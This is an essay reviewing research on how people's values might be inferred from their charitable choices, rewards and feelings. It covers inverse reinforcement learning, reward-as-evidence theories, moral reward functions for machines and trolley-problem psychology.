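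Whether a choice counts as an error also depends on what the model includes. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* (2025) uses a similar formula but adds a fairness term that lowers a proposal's value in proportion to the gap between the two payments. Someone who dislikes such gaps might turn down $80 for himself and $20 for his partner in favour of $50 each. With the average weights, this would count as a mistake under the simpler model, because 0.006 × 30 − 0.001 × 30 = 0.15, which favours accepting. If he gave fairness enough weight, refusing would match his preferences. Hutcherson and colleagues also tested a version in which the weights depend on which person would come out ahead. It predicted choices better, but they report that it made no qualitative difference to their conclusions.

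For the study of charity, the model is mainly a reason not to infer much from a single gift. Carla may give to the cancer charity once because she is distracted, but a random slip is a poor explanation if she gives whenever the appeal includes a photograph and not otherwise.

*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (2024) reports that some people seem to "give in" reluctantly when asked to donate, but no more so when the recipient is identified. These people might agree with a model that treats their generosity as a mistake, though the mistake would come from pressure rather than noise.

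### Splitting a gift

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) offered donors a new option to find out what they want. They asked Americans to name their favourite charity, then described a deworming programme that experts consider about 100 times as effective as a typical charity. Participants could keep $100 or give away some or all of it, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision.

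When people had to choose one charity, 82.3% chose their favourite and 17.7% chose the deworming programme. When they could also divide the gift equally, 51.6% did so, 45.6% gave only to their favourite and 2.7% gave only to deworming. The average amount given to deworming rose 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51, and total giving didn't change reliably.

The people who chose their favourite when they could not split knew about the difference in effectiveness, and real money was at stake. Some of them may have thought, as Carla would, that the money ought to go to the deworming programme, but others may have agreed with Ben. The share of people who gave deworming nothing fell by almost half when splitting was possible, so many of those who chose their favourite probably cared about deworming to some extent.

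In Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent*, Greene says that people like giving "with the heart and with the head". On this reading, a donor feels drawn to a favourite charity but judges deworming to be more effective, and splitting the donation satisfies both the feeling and the judgement. The evidence for two motives is fairly good. When people could pair their favourite with one of three other charities, 56% chose the one described as highly effective, 21% chose one described as popular, and 22% chose one with no special description. So they weren't dividing their money merely because they liked variety.

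People who split also rated how much each option supported a cause that was personal to them. They rated the equal split much closer to giving everything to the favourite (10.4 points away) than to giving everything to deworming (20.5 points). When they rated effectiveness, the split came exactly halfway, 11.3 points from each. These donors could distinguish personal meaning from effectiveness. Half a gift apparently provided most of the personal meaning, while effectiveness rose steadily with the money.

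But one ordinary set of preferences can produce all these choices. Let *f* be the fraction of the gift that goes to the favourite, and suppose that a donor wants to make this as large as possible:

U = √(3*f*) + √(1 − *f*)

Because of the square roots, the first dollars to each charity add the most to the score. Giving everything to the favourite scores 1.73 and giving everything to deworming scores 1, so a donor who must choose one picks the favourite. An equal split scores 1.93, so the donor takes it when it is available. If free to choose any proportion, the donor gives 75% to the favourite, for a score of 2. That happens to match the median when Caviola and Greene let people choose their own proportions. Another of their experiments also found diminishing returns. Raising the favourite's share from 10% to 40% made another 15% of participants willing to split, but raising it from 60% to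 90% added only 5%.

The formula doesn't specify what its two terms represent. The second might represent a judgement that effectiveness matters, or the pleasant feeling of having been sensible, which Caviola and Greene call a "competence glow". They also mention that people may want to appear balanced, to others or to themselves. In another of their experiments, people rated someone who split a donation between a favourite charity and an effective one as warmer than someone who gave only to the effective charity, and more competent than someone who gave only to the favourite. A person could split a donation to make that impression without having any view about which charity deserved the money.

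Most splitters clearly weren't acting on a judgement that only the amount of good matters, because that would have meant giving everything to deworming. If deworming does 100 times as much good per dollar as the favourite, each dollar moved to deworming does more good, and a few dozen dollars are far too little to change that. Even those who split therefore either saw some further reason to support their favourite or didn't fully follow their judgement.

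Caviola and Greene later built a website, Giving Multiplier, where donors can split a gift between any American charity and a recommended one. The more they give to the recommended charity, the larger the matching contribution. In the site's first 14 months, the median donor gave 60% to the recommended charity. By late 2024 the site had raised $3.4 million, according to Social Science Space's *Social Science Bites*. These donors were spending their own money, which makes it less likely that people split gifts only to please experimenters. But the site attracted people who were open to the idea, and the matching money gave them another reason to favour the recommended charity.

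Two donors who both split their money equally could therefore differ in whether the split reflects their considered judgement. One weighs loyalty to a local hospice against the health of distant children and concludes that an equal split is right. The other thinks the whole sum should have gone to deworming but gave half to the hospice because they couldn't bear to leave it out. To tell them apart, Caviola and Greene would have had to ask each donor which division they thought was right.

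## Inferring a person's values from choices and rewards

Asking the two donors whether they think an equal split is right may not give a reliable answer, because people may flatter themselves and some have never thought about it. Computer scientists have therefore tried to infer what people value from what they do. If they succeeded, they might learn that a donor cares twice as much about the hospice as about deworming. That would be a fact about the donor, and would leave open whether deworming deserves more.

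### Working backwards from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given and the task is to find behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the observer assumes that the person always does whatever brings the most reward over time.

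Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits whatever the person does, because it makes every course of action equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which option is best. Observers can reduce the rest by watching the person in more situations.

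But people also make mistakes. Many methods allow for this by treating people as *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose a donor makes ten gifts, nine to charity A, which sends a photograph, and one to the health fund. The ratio of the two probabilities is 9, so the observer infers that A's value is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. This inference is wrong if the photograph sways the donor against their own judgement each time. The mistake is systematic rather than random, so watching another thousand gifts would make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

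In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a single planner that produces π for every reward function.

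Take a donor who pays a child's school fees whenever a photograph comes, and otherwise gives to the health fund:

| What the donor values | How the donor chooses |
|---|---|
| Paying the fees if a photograph comes, and giving to the fund if not | Picks the best option |
| The good that the fund does | Picks the best option, unless a photograph comes |
| Avoiding exactly the gifts in the top row | Picks the worst option |
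| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |

All four explanations predict the same gifts. More data would not help an observer choose among them, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. A program that already contains the donor's behaviour needs only a line or two more to add that the donor wants to behave that way, or wants nothing. The sensible explanation also has to specify how strongly photographs sway the donor, and real biases involve many such details. In one experiment, thinking of an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity therefore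 favours the silly explanations. It also can't be used to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite, because reversing both the values and the planner hardly lengthens the program.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the program for the sensible explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are always longer than silly ones.

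People nevertheless guess each other's aims all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare their result to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. The "ought" here is only the donor's own reward function, so the comparison can mislead. An observer who assumes that photographs distort this donor's choices can infer that the donor values the fund more, without assuming that the fund deserves the money. An observer could use the same kind of assumptions to infer what a slaveholder valued, without endorsing those values.

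Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues supply more information at the start. They note that the rewards learned by such methods usually aren't tied to any particular human value, so they begin with a list of labels for the values that matter in a given setting. Their program then learns how well each action serves each value, and what weight each agent gives to it:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They assume that values are the main influence on what the agents do. That assumption is reasonable for a simulation, but it is in doubt when the donor opens a letter with a photograph in it.

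### Why Miriam got vaccinated

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An inverse reinforcement learning program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. The program would then also fail to predict her related preferences, such as preferring not to sit next to a colleague who has flu.

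De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for a psychological fact, and invites readers to replace it with "desire" or "preference" if they like. He proposes that the value of an outcome *o* to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(*o*) is what outcome *o* is worth to the person in itself. The impact of *o* on another outcome *x* is how much better the person expects things to be, with respect to *x*, if *o* happens than if it doesn't. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks she has a 5% chance of catching it if she is vaccinated and a 15% chance if she isn't. The impact of the vaccination is then (0.05 × −10) − (0.15 × −10) = 1. If being vaccinated is worth nothing to her in itself, its total value is also 1.

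If Miriam learned that she was already immune, the impact would fall to 0 and she would have no reason to go. A program that had assigned a reward of 1 to being vaccinated would still predict that she would go.

The fault here lies more in a model of the world that leaves out flu than in inverse reinforcement learning. If the model included what vaccines are for, a program could assign the reward to staying healthy, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that existing forms of reinforcement learning provide the basic tools for this. But Miriam might also have gone to protect her elderly father or to please her employer, and we can't tell which from one vaccination. De Font-Reaulx relies on background knowledge in such cases. For example, if we know that Ben hates anchovies and he takes a can of them off a shelf, we will suppose that he mistook it for tuna. This knowledge serves the same purpose as Armstrong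 and Mindermann's extra assumptions.

De Font-Reaulx's approach has a clear advantage when there is no behaviour to observe. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. In the same way, people can predict each other's attitudes to disasters that have never happened.

He leaves open whether a machine, or a friend, should give a cigarette to someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless. An observer might establish that this person wants a cigarette, and also that they would not want one if they knew the risks. But whether to give them one is an ethical question that neither fact settles.

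### What plays the part of reward in people?

Vaccination is valuable because it helps people avoid flu, and avoiding flu may be valuable partly because it avoids pain. This chain of reasons has to end in something worth having in itself, which the formula represents by *r*. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a 2026 talk, de Font-Reaulx asks what *r* corresponds to in people and finds two requirements that seem to conflict. Reward has to be simple enough for a brain to produce from birth, because the update rule learns from it. But it also has to be what people ultimately aim at, and people aim at things like proving theorems and bringing up happy children.

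On the view he calls *nativism*, reward consists of innate signals set off by things like rich food, sex and injury. Such signals are well suited to teaching. But if they were also what people aimed at, love and science would matter to people only as ways of producing them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly (*wireheading*). People tend to regard such behaviour, like endless scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and they can resist it. Like the motivational hedonist, a nativist could answer that people now find the thought of a life at the button unpleasant. But that would explain only why they don't press it, not why they think they would be missing something if they did.

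Alternatively, reward may come from reaching goals that people have acquired, as Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* (2019). They start from the fact that nature, unlike a video game, doesn't award points. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the brain itself has to determine that it counts as a reward. They propose that the brain stores target levels, or *setpoints*, for basic needs such as food and water, and that people acquire others for things such as money, professional status and moral worth. Reward is then a reduction in the person's distance from these targets.

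Suppose someone is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Their straight-line distance from having enough of both is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking one unit of water reduces it to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, which gives a reward of 0.76. For someone who is equally hungry but only 1 unit short of water, the same drink reduces the distance from 3.16 to 3, which gives a reward of 0.16. The theory thus explains why a glass of water is less rewarding to someone who has nearly had enough, without anyone having to assign the rewards.

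In an experiment that Juechems and Summerfield cite, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the difference between the two numbers, and did not depend on the total. But as Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge, both animals were ultimately worth money, so the experiment gives only preliminary support to the idea that the brain keeps separate goals in balance.

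De Font-Reaulx objects that people have to get their goals from somewhere. If they learn to want to be lawyers, that learning needed a target of its own. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that it would be circular to say that people choose goals for their reward if reward is progress towards a goal. They suggest that simple needs might give rise to more complex goals, and that friends and advertisers also influence which goals people adopt, but concede that they do not know how this happens. De Font-Reaulx adds that solving a famous problem in mathematics and eating calories play such different roles in a person's life that it would be odd if both were reward in the same sense.

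*AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that people seem to use several systems to learn what is valuable. If these systems have different reward functions, a person has no single reward function to infer, however much an observer knows.

### Reward signals as evidence

In De Font-Reaulx's own solution, people learn from reward signals but aim at *basic value*, a hidden quantity that the signals are evidence about. He compares this with sight. Signals from the eye help a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the signals. In an online discussion, a commenter called paul_dfr describes the same contrast as one between "constitutive" and "evidential" readings of reward.

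If reward is evidence, other evidence should be able to change what people want. Someone looking forward to a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite. The theory also explains what is wrong with wireheading. A reward signal that people produce by pressing a button is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it comes from can disregard it.

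A learner could still reach accurate estimates without reasoning about evidence at all. Let u(s, a, s′) be the basic value of taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state s′, and let *o* be the signal the learner then receives. De Font-Reaulx's condition is that the signal must be *conditionally unbiased*, meaning that for every such step its average equals the basic value:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

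If this holds, a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state can apply the ordinary update rule to *o*, and its estimates will converge on the true long-term values. Individual signals can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out. For example, a bowl of lentils with a basic value of 0.6 can produce signals of 0.3 and 0.9 equally often, because they average 0.6.

In his example of failure, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose lentils have a basic value of 0.6 but produce an average signal of 0.2, while cola has a basic value of 0.1 but an average signal of 0.9. The learner will come to rate cola far above lentils, and drinking more cola will never correct the mistake.

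The learner also can't tell from the signals alone whether the condition holds, because checking it would require comparing the signals with basic value. Reading the label on the can would help only someone who already had another reason to think that health matters.

De Font-Reaulx denies that his theory commits him to *value realism*, the view that things in the world really have value. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, which is to drive motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. He says it is a further question whether anything in the world could make Kurt's estimates accurate.

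That seems right about Kurt, but the sugar example seems to need an answer to the further question. The cola drinker is making a mistake only if something gives healthy eating, rather than sugar, basic value for them. Suppose they love cola, drink it every day and never regret it. An observer would need some reason to say that they are tracking health badly rather than tracking sugar well. If they wished they drank less, that would be a reason, but the wish would come from their considered judgement and not from the reward signal.

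### Explaining a reward away

Wentworth's model is of the same kind. In it, the brain attaches a high value to sports cars to explain the rewards it gets around them. He and Lorell develop the model in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, starting from the way people talk. Someone may say they thought they wanted a thing but found it dull when they got it, as if they had been wrong about a fact. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people have beliefs about their own values and treat rewards as evidence about those values.

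Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them, and takes this as a sign that they are good. On learning that escamoles are ant larvae, the person feels disgusted and lowers their estimate of how good the dish is. Then somebody mentions that escamoles are very healthy, and the person raises the estimate again, this time without any new reward. Finally, the person reflects that people are automatically disgusted by insects in their mouths. The person would have felt disgust whatever they valued, so it is weak evidence about their values, and they partly reverse the earlier reduction.

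Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose the donor opens a letter from charity A, sees a photograph of a smiling child and feels a glow. The donor may value the child's schooling or have a hard-wired response to smiling children. Let the probability that the donor values the schooling be 0.5 and the probability that the donor has the hard-wired response be 0.2. Assume that the two are independent, that either is enough to produce the glow and that nothing else could.

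The donor would feel no glow only if both causes were absent, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of a glow is 0.6. Since valuing the schooling guarantees a glow, feeling one raises the probability that the donor values it from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Later the donor feels the same glow at a toothpaste advertisement and realises that they do have the response. It would have produced the glow whether or not they valued the schooling, so the probability that they value it returns to 0.5. It doesn't fall below 0.5, because a reward that has been explained away isn't evidence against valuing something.

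Explaining away can also be partial. If the response produced a glow only half the time, the probability would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67.

The assumption of independence is more questionable. If Byrnes is right that people's concerns grow out of innate drives, the donor may have come to care about children's schooling because of an innate response to their smiles. Suppose four out of five people with this response come to value children's schooling. Discovering the response would then leave the probability that the donor values it at 0.8, giving the donor little reason to distrust the glow. Showing that a feeling has an innate source therefore discredits it as evidence of a value only if the value doesn't tend to come from the same source.

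### Which rewards are errors?

One could object that nothing determines which rewards are errors. A person who enjoys a drug can say that it interferes with their reward system, or that it has shown them something they value, and both explanations are consistent with every reward they have felt. A reader's comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell's second essay, suggests that the choice between these explanations may itself come from feeling. People who dislike the thought of themselves taking the drug will disown the rush, as Byrnes's smoker disowns the urge to smoke.

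Wentworth and Lorell compare rewards to a television showing an object that exists only on the screen. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, viewers conclude that the television has broken, not that half the object has turned into a blue square, because televisions often break this way. Drugs are a similarly well-known way of disturbing rewards. On their account, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly summarises the person's rewards. They accept that this is an empirical claim, and that a sceptic about values would be right if no such summary existed.

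The test gives a sensible answer in some cases. Rats normally avoid very salty water but seek it out when they are short of salt. It is simpler to say that they always value having the right amount of salt than to say that their values change. But if ageing or pregnancy changes someone's rewards for years, two sets of values may summarise the rewards better than one, and then it makes sense to say that the person's values have changed.

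In harder cases, Wentworth and Lorell accept that the data may never be enough to determine what a person values, and they compare values to the temperature of a gas. In a statistical model, someone who knew the speed of every molecule would still be slightly uncertain of the temperature, but the concept of temperature would be useful. Similarly, two people with the same rewards could reach different conclusions about their values because they started from different assumptions.

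This is a large concession, because the uncertainty about a gas is tiny, whereas the uncertainty about the drug is between opposite answers. The donor's glow at photographs raises the same problem, since it could be interference or a sign that the donor values helping children they can picture. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, but a similar argument applies here, since any set of values will fit any series of rewards if we count enough of the rewards as errors. Requiring a compact summary rules out many of these combinations, but the shortest one may not match what the person would say on reflection.

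The first essay connects a person's rewards to their beliefs about their own values. It does not establish what they ought to value, although its title refers to a bridge from "is" to "ought". A sadist who felt a thrill at someone's pain might dismiss it as an accident of his brain, or might conclude that he values cruelty. The second conclusion could be accurate without making cruelty any better. Wentworth draws this distinction in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), where he argues that people use "human values" and "goodness" for different things and that defining one as the other only causes confusion.

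### Values in the way people divide their options

All these methods assume that the observer knows which options the person was choosing between. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the way people divide up their options can contain some of their values. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, and her conscious thoughts and feelings fit her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different lunch.

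In reinforcement learning, such a division is called a *state space*. An engineer who builds a robot to escape from mazes can choose the division that best helps it earn rewards, so the division adds no information about the robot's purpose beyond the rewards themselves. Aronowitz argues that people's divisions come partly from other sources, including language, culture and their own past. In one experiment, people pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun in a film. French speakers, but not German speakers, were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which French tends to mark with a new verb.

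Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent. In one sense she no longer cares about mixing meat and dairy, and in another she still does. She could become consistent either by changing how she plans lunch or by changing her explicit values to match how she plans it. A simpler account would be that Masha has kept a habit after giving up the values behind it.

The simpler account has some support, because French speakers presumably don't value changes of direction, so a division can influence thought without expressing a value. Aronowitz also says she found no experiments on whether people's past values survive in how they divide their options now. Masha doesn't value keeping meat and dairy apart by the definition of considered valuing used here, because she would not defend it. If the question still affects what she eats, the old rule may have some psychological value for her, but the evidence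 would be more convincing if she also felt slightly reluctant to mix them.

Even if Masha's divisions aren't values, an observer who ignores them will misread her. The same is true of donors. Someone who asks every December, "Which local charity shall I support this year?" never compares the hospice with the health fund, so an observer could learn very little from ten years of gifts to the hospice about how this person would rank the two.

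### Reading a reward function as a moral theory

Suppose an observer solved all these problems and gave a machine a reward function that described a person's moral values. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask which moral notions such a function could represent. They follow the standard view that an action is either right or wrong. Rewards come in degrees, so on this view a reward can't represent rightness, but it might represent a reason for or against an action, or an amount of goodness.

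Neither fits well, because a single number leaves out too much. Going for a run is good for your health but uncomfortable. A reward of 2 for the run could mean 5 for health and −3 for discomfort, or 2 for health and no discomfort. In moral cases, the missing part can matter afterwards. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child, you do the right thing, but you still owe your friend an apology. A single reward for saving the child doesn't record that you also had a reason to go to dinner.

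Knoks and Slavkovik also think a machine needs a moral reward function separate from the one for its other goals, since what is best for an agent can be morally bad. They criticise a project that taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The program learned a set of rewards from demonstrations, but these rewards mixed the intended moral penalties with ordinary points for playing well. They conclude that there is no basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

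In an older example, "Cake or Death", a machine isn't told whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking a cake earns a reward of 1 in one possible situation, and killing three people earns 3 in the other. Before acting, the machine can ask a companion which situation it is in. If the two are equally likely and the wrong action earns nothing, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking straight away, 1.5 for killing straight away and 2 for asking first. The designers concluded from this that the machine had found the sensible policy. But as Knoks and Slavkovik point out, a machine following that policy will kill three people if the companion says it is in the second situation, and this reward function counts that as the morally best action. They call the underlying moral theory very odd. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on their own moral views.

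Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design with several reward functions, one for each value, because it leaves room for different kinds of reason. In the version they discuss, the machine ranks the values and always satisfies the higher one first. If preventing harm ranked above keeping promises, the machine would break a solemn promise whenever doing so spared someone a stubbed toe. The weighted sum that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use avoids this, because a serious promise can outweigh a trivial harm. But each value's weight stays the same in every situation, even though a promise extracted by threats should presumably count for less.

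Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the ranked version includes the machine's own goal among its ethical values and allows that goal to outrank some of the others. Calling a goal ethical doesn't make it ethical, and the same is true of rewards learned from people. If an observer learned a slaveholder's reward functions from his behaviour and labelled one of them "justice", a machine that maximised that function would pursue whatever he had treated as just.

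## Are feelings evidence of what is morally right?

The judgement that the slaveholder was wrong about justice has to start from something, and most people start at least partly from feelings, such as being appalled at the sight of a man beating a dog. If such reactions are no evidence at all of what is right, it is hard to say what would be.

### From the desired to the desirable

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued that the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable as an end, and not just as a means, is that people desire it. He compared desire with the senses, since the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Because everyone desires their own happiness, he concluded that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.

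The philosopher G. E. Moore thought Mill's comparison of "desirable" with "visible" was an obvious blunder. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he wrote that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what ought to be desired, just as "detestable" means what ought to be detested. If Moore is right, Mill's argument shifts between two meanings of "desirable". When the word means "able to be desired", people's desires prove that happiness is desirable, but not that it is good. When it means "worth desiring", the comparison with "visible" fails, because people also have bad desires.

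Boone (2025), in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, defends Mill by arguing that he was asking by what faculty people know what is good as an end, and that his answer was desire. Like eyesight, desire can be mistaken, and a closer look can correct it. On this reading, desiring a thing is evidence that it is good but does not make it good. Boone adds that Mill's *System of Logic* sharply separates statements of what is from statements of what should be, so Mill is unlikely to have confused the two in *Utilitarianism*.

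This clears Mill of equivocation, but he still has to make the large assumption that people's desires are on the whole a response to what is good. Someone who doubts their eyes can touch or measure the object, but it is less clear what they could check a desire against, except other desires.

Mill's last step has a separate problem. If each of a hundred diners wants their own dinner, it doesn't follow that any of them wants the other ninety-nine to eat. Mill could say that a good counts equally whoever enjoys it, so the goods add up. That may well be true, but it is an ethical premise that doesn't follow from each diner's desire for their own dinner.

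### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Some philosophers think certain moral feelings are worse than fallible. They often cite cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one case, a person can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people would turn the trolley but would not push the stranger, although either act would kill one person and save five.

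The refusal to push is a typical *deontological* judgement, meaning one that treats some acts as wrong even when they have the best results. A *consequentialist* judgement goes by results alone. Joshua Greene, the psychologist who also studied how donors split their gifts, proposed that emotional processes produce the first kind of judgement and slower reasoning the second. He and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that people should distrust the first kind. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

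1. The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is "personal", meaning close up and direct.
2. Whether a harm is personal in this sense is morally irrelevant.
3. So these processes respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no real weight.

In support of premise 2, Singer says it makes no moral difference whether a killer used a method available to our distant ancestors or one that only modern technology allows.

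Berker distinguishes this argument from three weaker ones that readers can easily mistake for it. The first is that deontological intuitions should be dismissed because they are emotional, but emotions might be a good way of noticing what matters. The second is that these intuitions are crude shortcuts, but nobody can tell a shortcut leads to the wrong answer without knowing the right one. The third is that they evolved for life in small groups, but the abilities behind consequentialist intuitions, and behind mathematics, presumably evolved too.

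Cushman (2013) explains the two kinds of judgement without opposing emotion to reason, since people would have no motive to save five lives unless doing so mattered to them. In his view, the judgements differ in what people attach value to. A *model-based* learner predicts what an action will lead to and values it for those outcomes. A *model-free* learner values the action itself, according to how it has turned out before, and keeps no record of why.

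Experimenters can tell the two apart by training a rat to press a lever for food, letting it eat until it loses interest in food, and then returning it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, although it no longer wants the food.

Pushing people could work in the same way. Suppose that experience has given violent pushing a value of −10, that pushing the stranger is worth 4 because it saves four more lives than it takes, and that the learning rate is 0.1. A model-free learner who pushed him would revise the value only to −10 + 0.1 × (4 + 10) = −8.6, and the value would not rise above zero until the twelfth push. A model-based learner could give the push a positive value after only hearing how the trolley case works.

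Cushman cites an experiment in which people performed pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched somebody else do the same things or made similar but harmless movements. They knew that nobody would get hurt, and if imagining an injury had caused the reaction, watching should have caused it too. In other studies, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five, even when the questions were asked two years apart. Their answers were weakly related at best to how upset they said they would be to see a footballer break his leg.

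In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) objects that people find many actions aversive, such as cleaning up a stranger's vomit, without judging them wrong. Cushman's theory also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, but Ayars finds little evidence that they do. So the theory may explain why pushing feels bad without fully explaining why people call it wrong.

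Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, bases a new argument on Cushman's mechanism. Violent pushing almost always does harm, so people learn to recoil from it, and it is good that they do. But the footbridge case stipulates that this push will have the best possible result. Greene compares people who trust their horror here to rats that keep pressing the lever. In his analogy, one rat defends pressing as its duty, and another says that any rat of good character would press. A third notices that the food is doing nobody any good and stops, though it still feels a little uneasy.

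### Where the moral premise comes in

Berker's main objection is that the argument from irrelevant features barely depends on neuroscience. Deleting the word "emotional" from premise 1 leaves the argument exactly as strong. It depends instead on premise 2, which no brain scan could establish.

He also doubts that premise 2 would still hold if we described more accurately what people respond to. Hardly anyone thinks that closeness matters in itself. But if people are responding to something like whether the agent creates a new threat to somebody, many philosophers would say this matters a great deal. And premise 4 doesn't follow unless consequentialist intuitions respond better to what is morally relevant. A critic could say that they ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the stranger who dies is not one of the people who benefit.

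This seems right about premise 2 but a little ungenerous about premise 1. People often don't know what they are responding to, and it took experiments to suggest that a harm seems worse when the person causing it uses their own muscles. A donor could likewise learn from experiments on the identified-victim effect that a photograph had increased their gift, but they would still have to judge whether a photograph is a good reason to give more.

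Greene's 2017 argument appears to avoid premise 2, since he claims only that the horror of pushing comes from cases unlike the footbridge. But he assumes that the horror is an estimate of the consequences. If people have instead learned to recognise when someone is using another person as a tool, the footbridge would be a clear instance of what they learned to recognise, and their horror would not be a mistake. We need a view about what makes actions wrong to choose between these descriptions of what the feeling *should* track.

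### Feelings that have learned something

The philosopher Peter Railton takes a more favourable view of moral feelings. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues against treating them as automatic responses and describes the affective system as a flexible learning system. In one of his examples, a defence lawyer has the evidence on her side but senses that she is losing the jury. She can't say why, but she drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins the case.

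Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, applies this view to the trolley cases. He suggests that people who imagine pushing the stranger don't just consult a stored value for pushing. They quickly picture how the act would feel, how it would look to others and what sort of person could do it. To explore this, he polled students in his ethics classes on several cases in which one bystander could die so that five others live:

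| What the agent does | Should do it | Would trust a friend less for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls a lever to divert the trolley | 85% | 18% |
| Pushes a man off the footbridge | 41% | 78% |
| Beckons a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | 42% | 79% |
| Waves five workers off the track, knowing that a sixth will step onto it | 87% | 13% |
| Pushes a man onto a suicide bomber who is about to board a crowded bus | 70% | 20% |

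The beckoning and waving cases are hard to explain by an aversion to violence, since both involve a friendly gesture from a distance. Most students also approved of the push in the bus case, even though it was violent. These answers fit Railton's suggestion that the students were judging agents as well as actions. Other research supports their distrust, because people who are more willing to push the man off the footbridge tend to score higher on psychopathy scales.

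These were informal polls of about 30 to 45 students, who saw one another's answers, and the cases differ in many ways. Railton also argues that a mere habit should fade, whereas philosophers who have thought about the footbridge for years still feel uneasy about pushing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because none of them has pushed anybody and seen five people survive as a result, which is the kind of experience that would retrain a model-free learner.

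Even if Railton is right about what the students noticed, their feeling may be better evidence about the person than about the act. Although 41% of them thought one should push the man, none said they would trust a friend more for having done it. By the end of one term, 56% favoured pushing him. Railton doesn't conclude that they were right, and he accepts that a dislike of callous people is not a decisive reason to let five people die.

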